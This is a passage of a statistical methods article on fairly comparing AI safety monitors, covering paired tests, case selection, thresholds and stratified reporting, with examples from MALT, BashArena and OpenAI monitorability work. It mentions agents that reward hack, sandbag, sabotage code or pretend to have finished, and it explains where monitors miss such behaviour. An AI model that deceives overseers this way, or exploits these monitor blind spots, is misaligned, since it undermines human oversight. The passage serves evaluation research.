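and compares it with the standard normal distribution. Here z is 8/√14, or 2.14, which gives a p-value of 0.033. The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities of an 11–3 split and all more uneven ones, in both directions, and gives 0.057. A compromise called mid-p counts the observed split at half its probability and gives 0.035. With the usual cutoff of 0.05, the choice of version decides whether the result is significant.

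In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared versions of the test in 9,595 settings with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. A test with a 5% cutoff should report a difference in at most 5% of such samples. The exact test averaged 2.0%, so it is much stricter than intended and misses real differences. Mid-p averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The usual version exceeded 5% in 29% of the settings, but never exceeded 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend mid-p and advise against the exact test. The exact test is still common. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents respect limits on their authority, and *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) both use it to compare results on the same items.

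The share of discordant cases also determines how large a test has to be. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(share of discordant cases / number of cases)

In its example, two systems for answering questions about videos differed on 35 of 200 questions, so the test could reliably detect only differences of 8.3 points or more. For M and N, the smallest difference that 1,000 random labels could reliably detect is 1.05 points, which is more than the true difference of 0.8. To detect that difference, the evaluator would need about 1,700 random labels, only about 24 of them on discordant cases. If the evaluator samples directly from the discordant cases, 25 labels give an 85% chance of a significant result, even with the exact test.

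A result that isn't significant can mean that the monitors rarely differ, or that they differ often in ways that cancel out. M and the third monitor have the same accuracy but give different verdicts on 2,200 transcripts. Someone who saw only the zero difference in accuracy might think they were interchangeable. *SudoBench* therefore reports the two counts behind each difference.

### Active comparison

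In *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2012) derived the best way to choose which cases to label when comparing models. Their examples were a buyer of a face recogniser who doesn't have its training images, and someone checking whether a new spam filter beats one trained on older mail. Their method draws cases from an unlabelled pool with unequal probabilities, labels them, and weights the results to correct for those probabilities. It uses the probabilities that minimise the variance of the estimated difference, which gives the test its greatest chance of detecting a real difference.

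For yes-or-no verdicts, a discordant case gets a relative probability of about 1, and a case on which the monitors agree gets a relative probability equal to the expected difference in their error rates. For M and N that difference is 0.008, so a discordant case is about 125 times as likely to be drawn. But the monitors agree on 98,600 cases, so those cases would still receive over a third of the draws, even though their labels can't change the difference in error rates. The method draws them because its estimate divides by the sum of the weights, which means the share of discordant cases has to be estimated from the sample. An evaluator who has run both monitors on the whole pool already knows that share and can skip the cases on which they agree.

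Sawade and colleagues also tested this simpler rule, which samples uniformly from the discordant cases, and found that it worked almost as well as the full method. Only those cases need labels, and they would make up 1.4% of the pool for M and N. In their experiments with two models, the full method needed 70–90% fewer labels than random sampling to pick the better model equally reliably. When they compared 13 object recognisers, they averaged the best sampling probabilities over all pairs, and the method saved about 70% of the labels.

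They also checked whether the method reports differences where none exist. In two tasks where the models predict a number, they randomly swapped the two models' predictions, which made the models equally good by construction. The test then reported a difference no more often than its significance cutoff allowed.

Disagreement-based learning uses the same simple rule when only two candidates remain. A comparison doesn't need either monitor to be perfect, though, because an error that both make doesn't affect the difference between them.

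### The maximum discrepancy competition

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) used the contestants' disagreements to rank eleven image classifiers in *I Am Going MAD*, which is short for maximum discrepancy. The classifiers had all learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and their accuracy on its standard test set ranged from 73% to 85%. The competition worked as follows:

1. The team collected 168,000 unlabelled photographs from Flickr and ran every classifier on all of them.
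2. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they picked the 30 photographs on which the two answers were furthest apart. They measured distance in WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts, so that confusing two breeds of dog counted for less than confusing a dog with a watermelon.
3. Both classifiers had to be at least 80% confident, and no more than three photographs could have the same predicted label.
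4. Five graduate students answered two questions about each photograph: does it show what the first classifier named, and does it show what the second one named?
5. The team combined the pairwise results into a single ranking.

This took 1,650 labelled photographs, and the number would have been the same for a pool of a billion. Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of them. Both were right on 32.9%, usually because the photograph showed two objects, and both were wrong on 13.6%. When two yes-or-no monitors disagree, exactly one is right, so every label counts in favor of one of them.

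The final ranking correlated at 0.89 with the ranking by ImageNet accuracy. The top two classifiers swapped places, and PNASNet-5-Large fell from third to seventh. VGG16BN and ResNet34, which were only 0.05 points apart on ImageNet, finished ninth and eleventh. The ranking hardly changed when the team used 16 or more photographs per pair instead of 30.

Wang and colleagues link some of these moves to the design of the networks, but the evidence is weak because there are only one or two classifiers of each design. There is also no way to tell whether PNASNet-5-Large would have fallen on a random sample of the Flickr photographs, because the 30 most extreme disagreements between two classifiers aren't a random sample of all their disagreements, and no weighting can make them one. Similarly, N is right on 79% of its discordant cases with M, but it could be wrong on most of those where the two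 monitors' scores differ most.

The team warns that the competition gives no absolute score and should complement ordinary accuracy. The competition works well for finding each contestant's most confident mistakes. To estimate a difference in accuracy, an evaluator should draw the discordant cases at random.

### Test sets filtered against one model

In active comparison, both monitors influence the choice of cases equally. Many hard test sets instead keep the cases that one model gets wrong, and that model or a closely related one may later appear in the ranking.

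Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this with language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used a filtering method called AFLite, in which an "adversary" model turns each example into a list of numbers. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on those numbers, removes the examples that most of them get right, and repeats this on what remains. The team filtered four datasets using each of 18 models as the adversary, then tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

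Filtering against stronger adversaries left harder examples. Most of the models scored 80–90% on MNLI, a language inference dataset, but none scored above 45% after filtering against the strongest adversary, compared with about 33% for guessing. The ranking of the models also depended on the adversary. When the adversary and the model being evaluated came from the same pretrained model, the evaluated model typically fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Filtering also kept a larger share of the examples on which human labellers had disagreed, so the comparisons depended more on doubtful labels.

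Phang and colleagues found signs of the same effect in test sets that people write to fool a model. RoBERTa-Large was the target for two rounds of one such set and scored clearly below chance on both, while most other models scored near chance. A score below chance suggests that the set consists mostly of the model's own mistakes, as with Pixtral-12B on the agent tasks it had helped to select.

The unstable rankings also have a less worrying explanation. If every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few lucky guesses can move a model several places. Luck can't explain why the models related to the adversary always moved in the same direction, so there are probably two separate effects.

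Changing the weights of cases can also reorder a ranking, even when every case is kept. In *How Robust are Model Rankings*, Mishra and Arunkumar (2021) rescored ten classifiers of film reviews, giving difficult reviews more weight and penalizing wrong answers. Eight of the ten changed places when difficult reviews were those that simple classifiers often got wrong, and nine did when they were those unlike the training texts. They conclude that accuracy ranks the models badly, but the experiment can't show which weights are closest to what users need.

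### The own-vote penalty

In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) proved why helping to select the cases puts a contestant at a disadvantage. Some benchmarks run a panel of models on a large set of questions and keep only those that fewer than half of the panel answer correctly. A member's answer affects whether a question is kept only when the other members' answers leave it exactly at the threshold. The benchmark then keeps the question if the member fails it and drops the question if the member answers it correctly.

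To put this in a formula, replace the member with an outside model. Let s be the member's score on the questions kept without its vote. Suppose its vote adds e questions and removes l, leaving a total of K. Its score then falls by

own-vote penalty = (e × s + l × (1 − s)) / K

No term in this formula can be negative, whatever the panel, threshold or questions. For example, if a member gets 40 of 100 questions right, and its vote replaces five of those with five it gets wrong, its score falls to 35 of 100.

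The formula gives the direction of the penalty but not its size. Li estimated the size from stored results on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, using random panels of models. For each panel member, he compared the tasks kept when an outside model replaced that member and the tasks kept when the same outside model replaced a different member. The penalty averaged 4.07 points with panels of 8 models and 0.39 with panels of 96. On MMLU, it was 6.48 points with 8 models and 1.03 with 64. A four-point penalty is enough to reorder a close ranking, and a panel of three to five simple predictors is smaller than all but the smallest panels Li tested.

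Changing the prompts after the vote removes only part of the penalty. BigCodeBench has a detailed and a short version of each task. When panels of 8 voted with their answers to the detailed version, members still lost 1.24 points on the short version, compared with 4.05 on the detailed one. The loss on the other version was about a third of the full penalty for every panel size, whichever version the panel voted on. This is an experimental finding, because the formula no longer guarantees a loss on these new answers.

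Selecting tasks by panel vote also lowers the scores of models related to the voters, but by less than it lowers the voters' own scores. Li compared panels in which four of the eight models came from one model line, such as Qwen, with panels that included only one of those four. Non-voting models from that line scored 0.66 points lower on the tasks the concentrated panels kept than on those the other panels kept. At least on this benchmark, keeping the models being compared off the panel therefore matters much more than keeping related models off.

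#### When the panel selects by disagreement

The proof covers filters that count correct answers. A panel selects disputed cases without using the correct answers, so adding a monitor to the panel can raise or lower that monitor's accuracy on them. If M joined the three simple predictors, the disputed cases would gain the 430 transcripts on which M disagrees with all three, 150 that they label harmless and 280 that they label harmful. M is right on 220 of these, or 51%, so its accuracy on the disputed cases would fall from 75% to 73.8%. Its accuracy would rise if it were right on more than 75% of them. N's accuracy would also fall, from 85% to 83.3%, even though N isn't on the panel, because it makes the same mistakes as M on those 430 transcripts.

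### How often a filtered set reverses a ranking

A lower score for one system doesn't always change the ranking. Li checked for changes by comparing every pair of systems on a filtered test set and on the full set it came from. He counted a reversal as established only if the two differences pointed in opposite directions and both were statistically significant after correcting for the number of pairs.

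| Kept cases | Pairs | Order differs | Range for random subsets | Established reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 276 | 4 | 1–9 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 276 | 2 | 0–6 | 0 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 | 0 |
| MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 | 0 |
| The same, systems scoring at least 30% on them | 595 | 7 | 1–8 | 0 |
| The same as two rows above, plus relatives of the voters | 11,781 | 909 | not computed | 36 |

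SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified are a useful baseline because nobody used model results to build them. The tasks in Lite were chosen by rules about their scope, and people reviewed the tasks in Verified. BigCodeBench-Hard does use model results, but it changes the order no more often than a random subset of the same size.

MMLU-Pro kept questions that at most four of eight models had answered correctly, then reviewed them further. On the kept questions, the order of systems changes far more often than chance would predict. Most of the changes involve weak systems that score 24–27%, where guessing gives 25%. Among systems that score at least 30%, the changes are within the normal range. This supports the idea that scores close to the guessing rate caused part of the instability that Phang and colleagues saw.

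In all 36 established reversals, the system that lost its lead descends from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b, and the Llama 2 line had four of the eight votes. The own-vote penalty seems to have caused these reversals by also affecting descendants of the voting models, though the later review of the questions may also have contributed.

"No reversal established" does not rule out a reversal. With thousands of pairs, a difference has to be large to count, so systems with similar scores could have swapped places without passing the test. The results suggest that filtering rarely reverses a clear lead, unless the systems perform near chance or are derived from the models that voted.

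Li also describes a study that rescored the top submissions to SWE-bench Verified on the tasks that some, but not all, of the top twenty had solved. The scores spread out and three neighbouring pairs swapped places, but a paired test still couldn't separate any neighbours. A task that all twenty solved, or that none did, isn't discordant for any pair among them. Dropping it widens the percentage gaps but doesn't strengthen the evidence, because the discordant counts b and c stay the same. The swaps presumably involved submissions outside the top twenty.

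### A hard set built without the judges' errors

You can check for a selection effect by building a second hard set without using the results of the monitors being compared. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for seven judges in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. Their benchmark, JudgeRevA-Standard, has 2,092 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair is correct, and the other contains one of four types of planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing important condition.

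The team made two hard sets. Hard-Empirical contains the 245 pairs on which at least one of the seven judges chose the wrong answer. For Hard-Constructed, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote pairs without using the judges' errors, adding a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the wrong one. This produced 139 usable pairs. The table gives each judge's accuracy on two types of error, averaged over both orders of the answers.

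| Judge | Invented facts, Empirical (152 pairs) | Invented facts, Constructed (39) | Omissions, Empirical (39) | Omissions, Constructed (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.4% | 80.8% | 59.2% | 36.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.2% | 76.9% | 70.5% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.3% | 71.8% | 56.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 66.7% | 61.5% | 38.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.2% | 56.4% | 66.7% | 56.7% |
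| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 42.3% | 64.1% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 26.9% | 62.8% | 51.7% |

The seven judges rank in exactly the same order on both sets for invented facts, but Claude Haiku 4.5 falls from first to last for omissions. It led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 11.3 points on Hard-Empirical, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this lead doesn't hold up on the other set.

They built the second set because they considered the first one circular, but circularity probably isn't why the lead disappeared. Hard-Empirical leaves out only the pairs that every judge got right, so it keeps every pair on which two judges differ. The gap between two judges, counted in pairs of answers, is therefore roughly the same as on the full benchmark. (It isn't exactly the same because the selection used one order of the answers and the scores use both.) A lead of 11.3 points on 39 pairs is about four pairs.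 Out of the 523 pairs with omissions in the full benchmark, that is less than one point, which could easily be chance.

The circularity does affect the absolute scores. GPT-4o-mini's 12.5% on invented facts is so low because its own mistakes put most of those pairs in the set. The circularity would also make an eighth judge look better than it is, because any mistakes it made on the 1,847 pairs that the first seven all got right would not count.

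Li and colleagues still draw the more general conclusion that overall accuracy doesn't predict how well a judge notices omissions. On Hard-Constructed, the two best judges on omissions are among the three worst overall. This is suggestive, but it depends on 30 pairs, and most of the judges score below the 50% expected from guessing. After the rewriting, the "correct" answer has a flaw and the wrong one has extra true content, so it may no longer be clear which is better. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the set and was tested on it, so the set isn't fully independent of the models being compared.

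### Rules for a fair comparison

These results suggest five rules for comparing monitors.

1. **Fix the predictors, flag rates and tie-breaking rules before scoring any contestant.** Otherwise an evaluator could try several panels and keep the one on which a favoured monitor wins, even without intending to.
2. **Keep contestants off the panel that selects the cases, and their close relatives too where possible.** If a relative has to be on the panel, include only one from each model line. A comparison of two monitors on a random sample of all their discordant cases is an exception, since it keeps every case that could separate them in the draw.
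3. **Publish each predictor's vote on each case.** Anyone can then rebuild the selection without a particular vote and see whether the ranking changes. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li also recommends naming the panel's members and their model lines, and reporting contestants that voted separately from those that didn't.
4. **Report b and c for every pair of monitors, with the smallest difference the test could detect.** A monitor's place in the ranking means little if it scores near chance, or if the gap to its neighbour is smaller than that difference.
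5. **Check the ranking on the full set.** The evaluator should count the discordant cases in every stratum, which takes no labels, and then label a random sample from each stratum that has any.

For the last check, the evaluator multiplies the difference found in each stratum's sample by the number of discordant cases in that stratum, then adds up the results. To compare M with the third monitor, for example, the evaluator might label 50 of their 1,400 disputed discordant cases and 50 of the 800 that the predictors call harmless. The third monitor would be right on about 39 of the first 50 and none of the second 50. Scaled up, it would get about 800 more verdicts right than M on the disputed cases and 800 fewer on the others, so the two would roughly tie, even though the third monitor would clearly win on the disputed cases alone.

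## Setting thresholds and reporting a monitor's results by stratum

Whoever runs the chosen monitor still has to set its alarm threshold, usually based on how many alarms people have time to read. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses language-model monitors to look for cheating in its evaluations and estimates that its staff can handle a false-positive rate of about 5%. In the invented pool, that rate would produce about 4,850 false alarms, compared with 1,890 at M's threshold.

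METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using performance measurements to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs. The measurements are useful for this only if they are taken at the threshold the monitor's operator will use.

### How AUROC can hide poor performance at a strict threshold

AUROC equals the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that average. Suppose monitor P ranks 1% of the harmless transcripts highest, then all the harmful ones, then the remaining harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.99. Monitor Q ranks 80% of the harmful transcripts above every harmless one and scores the other 20% at random, so its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, P catches none of the harmful transcripts and Q catches about 80%.

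Hollinsworth and colleagues found a milder version of this on BashArena, a set of tasks for agents with high-level access to a computer system. The table compares three detectors: Claude Haiku 5.5 reading the agent's actions, the agent's own model reading the same actions, and a probe that combines activations from six layers.

| Agent's model | Detector | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
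|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.976 | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Agent's own model | 0.957 | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Probe | 0.980 | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 51% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Agent's own model | 0.866 | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Probe | 0.972 | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | Agent's own model | 0.978 | 76% |
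| Kimi K3 | Probe | 0.991 | 92% |

On Qwen's runs, the probe leads Haiku by only 0.004 in AUROC but by 38 points in recall. When Qwen monitors its own runs, it has a lower AUROC than Haiku but higher recall at the strict threshold.

These rates are per step. Qwen's BashArena runs average about 66 steps, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about two false alarms for every three honest runs of that length. If the false alarms were independent, about half of those runs would have at least one. METR's 5% is a per-run rate, so it is stricter than it looks next to this 1%. Recall also depends on the unit, because an operator may need only one alarm to catch a harmful run. A report should therefore state whether each rate is per step or per run.

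### Scores that leave no strict threshold to choose

METR built a dataset called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) to test how reliable its monitors are. It contains 10,919 agent runs on software and research tasks, and people have reviewed 2,690 of them. The monitors look for reward hacking and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The reward hacking was unprompted, but most of the sandbagging comes from runs where METR told the agent to sandbag. Each monitor reads a transcript in chunks and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 10.

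The best monitor, GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging, which METR summarises as 80–90%. METR gives no figures for stricter rates and says only that there is "significant room for improvement". The dataset has too few harmless runs to measure very strict rates reliably. With 1,014 reviewed harmless runs, a measured rate of 1% is about ten false alarms, with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 1.8%, and a rate of 0.1% would be a single false alarm.

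METR also found that the monitors rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, which limits the available thresholds. If a monitor gives the top score to 3% of harmless runs, any threshold will flag either at least 3% of them or none.

The same problem affects the comparison of probes with text monitors. On SHADE-Arena, with Nemotron-3 Ultra as the agent, Claude Haiku 5.5 caught no harmful steps at a 1% false-positive rate, 17% at 2%, and 89% at 5%. The best probe at each of these rates caught 46%, 64% and 79%. Someone who could review 5% of harmless steps would choose Haiku. But Haiku caught nothing at 1% because of how refusals were scored. Haiku or its provider refused roughly 2% of the harmless steps, and Hollinsworth and colleagues gave every refusal the highest suspicion score, so refusals alone exceeded the 1% allowance. Refusals were rarer on BashArena, at most 0.6% of steps, but could still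 use up part of a 1% allowance.

Nemotron-3 Ultra's 0% recall when monitoring itself on BashArena is another example. It gave the top score to 1.03% of harmless steps, just over the limit. Flagging a random 97% of the steps with that score would have met the limit and kept nearly all the recall from flagging every one. A report should explain how ties and refusals were handled, since a recall of zero can otherwise look like a failure to detect anything.

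A monitor that outputs only yes or no has a single built-in threshold. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as yes-or-no monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one harmful and one benign. They report a miss rate (one minus recall) and a false alarm rate (the false-positive rate). Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (a correlation of −0.54), so part of the difference between models is how readily they flag a response.

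Two monitors can be hard to rank by their recall and false-positive rates. Suppose the first catches 80% of harmful cases with a 20% false-positive rate, and the second catches 50% with a 5% rate. If the second monitor also flagged a random 16% of the cases it passes, its false-positive rate would rise to about 20%, but its recall would be only 58%. Keeping a random quarter of the first monitor's flags would lower its false-positive rate to 5% and its recall to 20%. Each monitor has the higher recall at its own false-positive rate, so the choice depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept.

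Yang and colleagues also break their results down by type of misbehaviour. When they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise safety violations in code, its miss rate on those violations fell from 59% to zero, with false alarms on only 3% of the benign cases. But it missed 86% of the cases in which code exploited a loophole in the task. Training on sycophancy lowered the miss rate for almost every type of misbehaviour, but produced false alarm rates between 64% and 93%.

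### Multiplying the two rates

OpenAI wanted one number that could compare models even if they misbehave at different rates. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues multiply the true-positive rate (recall) by the true-negative rate (one minus the false-positive rate). They rejected F1 because it depends on how common harm is. A monitor with both rates at 99% has an F1 of 99% if half the cases are harmful, but only 66% if 1% are. The product is 98% either way. The product is also zero for a monitor that flags everything, while F1 can be high for that monitor when most cases are harmful.

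M's product is 0.874 × 0.980 = 0.857. If a looser threshold raised its recall to 95% and its false-positive rate to 9%, the product would rise to 0.865, even though the change would add about 6,800 false alarms and only about 240 catches. This happens because a percentage point of either rate counts about equally in the product, while the pool has 31 harmless transcripts for every harmful one. The product is therefore a poor guide to setting a threshold, though the imbalance matters little for the metric's purpose, which is comparing how easy different models are to monitor.

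Two monitors with opposite problems can also have the same product. A monitor that catches 60% of harm without any false alarms scores 0.6, and so does one that catches all harm but flags 40% of harmless cases. Guan and colleagues report the two rates separately for their tests of actual misbehaviour, such as sabotaging code, which shows that most of the low scores came from false alarms. The exception was a test in which tools failed and the agent could pretend to have finished.

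Guan and colleagues did not calibrate their monitors to a fixed false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, where they expect fewer false alarms. In their mathematics and physics tests, a monitor has to find evidence that the model used one of a few known solutions, and the model answered every scored case correctly. Those tests have no true negatives, so the team sets the true-negative rate to 1, which makes the score equal to recall. A monitor that labeled every case positive would get a perfect score, so the team also tested its monitors on handmade negative cases.

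### Whether the released data allow a breakdown

An evaluator needs three things to break results down by predictor disagreement: transcripts to run the simple predictors on, a label for each transcript, and the monitor's verdict on each transcript. None of the four releases includes all three.

| Evaluation | What the release provides | What a breakdown still requires |
|---|---|---|
| MALT | 7,179 transcripts with labels | Running the monitors again |
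| FIBS | Training data and trained probes | Labelled agent runs and each detector's scores |
| AutoMonitor-Bench | 3,010 labelled responses and code (promised) | Running the monitors again |
| OpenAI's tests | Most of the datasets and the code for the metric | Agent runs and monitor verdicts |

MALT comes closest to being usable, because METR has published its monitor prompts as well as the transcripts. But METR found some of the reward hacking by searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", so a keyword list would look better on MALT than on ordinary runs. The agreed-harmless stratum would also contain too few harmful runs without such words.

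The sandbagging cases have a worse giveaway, which is the model that produced each run. All 1,505 prompted runs come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas 988 of the 1,014 reviewed harmless runs come from Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4, and none come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A classifier could separate the two groups by learning to recognise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's style. This probably doesn't explain METR's own results, since its monitors weren't trained on these runs and did no better when METR told them which model they were reading. But it does rule out training a simple predictor on these cases.

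MALT also has 1,801 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that METR presumes are harmless but hasn't reviewed. METR expects about 6% of its unreviewed labels to be wrong, so even a perfect monitor would seem to have a false-positive rate of about 6% on these runs. An evaluator would have to review a sample of the runs before using them to test a strict threshold.

The FIBS training data can't replace the agent runs behind the published results. The training data consists mostly of short conversations with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced it for length and number of messages, so a rule based on length should do little better than guessing on it.

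AutoMonitor-Bench would be convenient once it is public. The simple predictors would have to read the responses, because both responses in a pair answer the same request, and a predictor that reads only the request must give them the same verdict and get exactly one right. Some labels may be doubtful, because for part of the benchmark Yang and colleagues used people's preferences between two answers to decide which one was misbehaviour, and the answer people liked less isn't always harmful.

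In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe their OpenAI release as datasets and reference code, with mocked outputs in place of real model and monitor outputs. After generating real outputs, an evaluator could break down the results of the misbehaviour tests by stratum. This wouldn't work for the tests that add a hint to the prompt to see whether it influences the model. Those tests compare how often the model gives an answer with and without the hint, so the evaluator can't tell which individual runs the hint changed.

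### M's results at one threshold

M flags 4,590 of the 100,000 transcripts. An operator can set this kind of threshold without labels, based on how many alarms people can read. Aiming for a particular false-positive rate requires labelled harmless cases, and the evaluator should set the threshold on some of them and measure the rate on others. Guan and colleagues split their data for a similar reason. When they selected test problems with a large apparent effect and measured the effect on the same samples, chance inflated the result. They now select problems using 60% of the samples and calculate the score from the rest.

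With the same threshold for every transcript, M's results are:

| Stratum | M's flags | Correct flags | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed harmless | 150 | 20% | 33% | 0.13% |
| Disputed | 2,720 | 35% | 80% | 25.9% |
| Agreed harmful | 1,720 | 99% | 95% | 5% |
| Whole pool | 4,590 | 59% | 87.4% | 1.95% |

The disputed cases produce 93% of the false alarms, so improving M there would save reviewers the most time.

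To treat the strata equally, an evaluator could reset the threshold in each one so that M's false-positive rate is 1.95% in all of them. Suppose M's recall then becomes 60% on the agreed-harmless cases, 30% on the disputed ones and 90% on the agreed-harmful ones. M would catch 2,034 of the 3,090 harmful transcripts, or 66%. The overall false-positive rate would be unchanged, but most of the false alarms would now come from the agreed-harmless stratum, which has only 90 harmful transcripts.

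Those figures describe a monitor with three thresholds, which no one is using. That monitor would also have to run the simple predictors on every transcript to choose a threshold. An operator could build such a system, but should then evaluate the monitor, predictors and thresholds together. To measure how well M ranks the disputed cases, the evaluator can calculate AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, within that stratum.

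### Sending disputed cases to a second reviewer

If the simple predictors run alongside M, the operator can send disputed cases to a second reviewer, such as a person or a more expensive model with fuller records. Suppose this reviewer catches 90% of the harmful disputed cases, wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, and makes mistakes independently of M within the stratum.

| Arrangement | Transcripts for the reviewer | Recall | False-positive rate |
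|---|---|---|---|
| M alone | 0 | 87.4% | 1.95% |
| Reviewer checks M's alarms on disputed cases | 2,720 | 84.3% | 0.22% |
| Reviewer decides every disputed case | 8,000 | 91.3% | 0.48% |

Having the reviewer check only M's alarms removes most of the false alarms but lowers recall, because the reviewer can cancel a correct alarm and never sees the cases M missed. Letting the reviewer decide every disputed case improves both recall and the false-alarm rate, but requires almost three times as many reviews. If the reviewer tended to make the same mistakes as M, checking the alarms would remove fewer false ones.

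Once a reviewer decides the disputed cases, M's figures of 80% and 25.9% no longer describe the outcomes of those cases. The report should give the results of the whole system, including the reviewer, and the number of reviews it needs. Someone other than the reviewer has to supply the labels, or the reviewer's decisions will be scored against their own labels and appear to contain no mistakes.

The agreed cases also become more important when the reviewer decides every disputed case, because their 150 misses then make up 56% of the total, up from 38% with M alone. A system that can adapt to its monitor may concentrate harm in cases that no simple check flags, so frequencies in ordinary traffic do not measure that risk.

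### What to put in the report

The final table reports M's results on the sample of 1,000 labels described earlier. M was wrong on 1 agreed-harmless, 109 disputed and 3 agreed-harmful transcripts, and the evaluator has to separate these mistakes into misses and false alarms. Suppose the agreed-harmless mistake was a false alarm, the disputed mistakes were 13 misses and 96 false alarms, and the agreed-harmful mistakes were all misses.

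None of the 508 labeled transcripts in the agreed-harmless stratum was harmful, so the table gives no recall for that stratum. The evaluator can still limit the false-positive rate there by counting M's flags, which requires no labels. M flagged only 150 transcripts in the stratum, so the rate can't be much above 0.17%, regardless of which transcripts were sampled. A single false alarm among the 508 would have scaled up to an estimate of 177 in the stratum, which is more than the total number of flags.

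Scaling up the labels gives about 3,026 harmful transcripts in the other two strata, of which M catches 2,679, or 89%. Allowing only for sampling error, the catch rate is between about 83% and 94%. The agreed-harmless sample contained no harmful transcripts, but that stratum could still contain as many as about 530. If M missed all of them, the bottom of the range would fall to about 71%.

Alongside the table, the report should state M's threshold, the unit it counts, the rules for ties and refusals, and the number of undecidable cases. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals, except that the one for overall recall also allows for the hidden harm.

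| | Agreed harmless | Disputed | Agreed harmful | Whole pool, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors | None of the three flags it | One or two flag it | All three flag it | Step count, tool rule and small language model, each flagging 5% |
| Transcripts | 90,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| M's flags | 150 | 2,720 | 1,720 | 4,590 |
| Sampling rate | 1 in 177 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 36 | Varies by stratum |
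| Labels | 508 | 437 | 55 | 1,000 |
| Harmful cases in the sample | 0 | 66 | 50 | 116 (about 3,026 when scaled up) |
| Recall | No estimate | 80% (69–88%) | 94% (84–98%) | 89% (71–94%) |
| False-positive rate | At most 0.17% | 26% (22–31%) | 0% (0–43%) | 2.0% (1.5–2.4%) |
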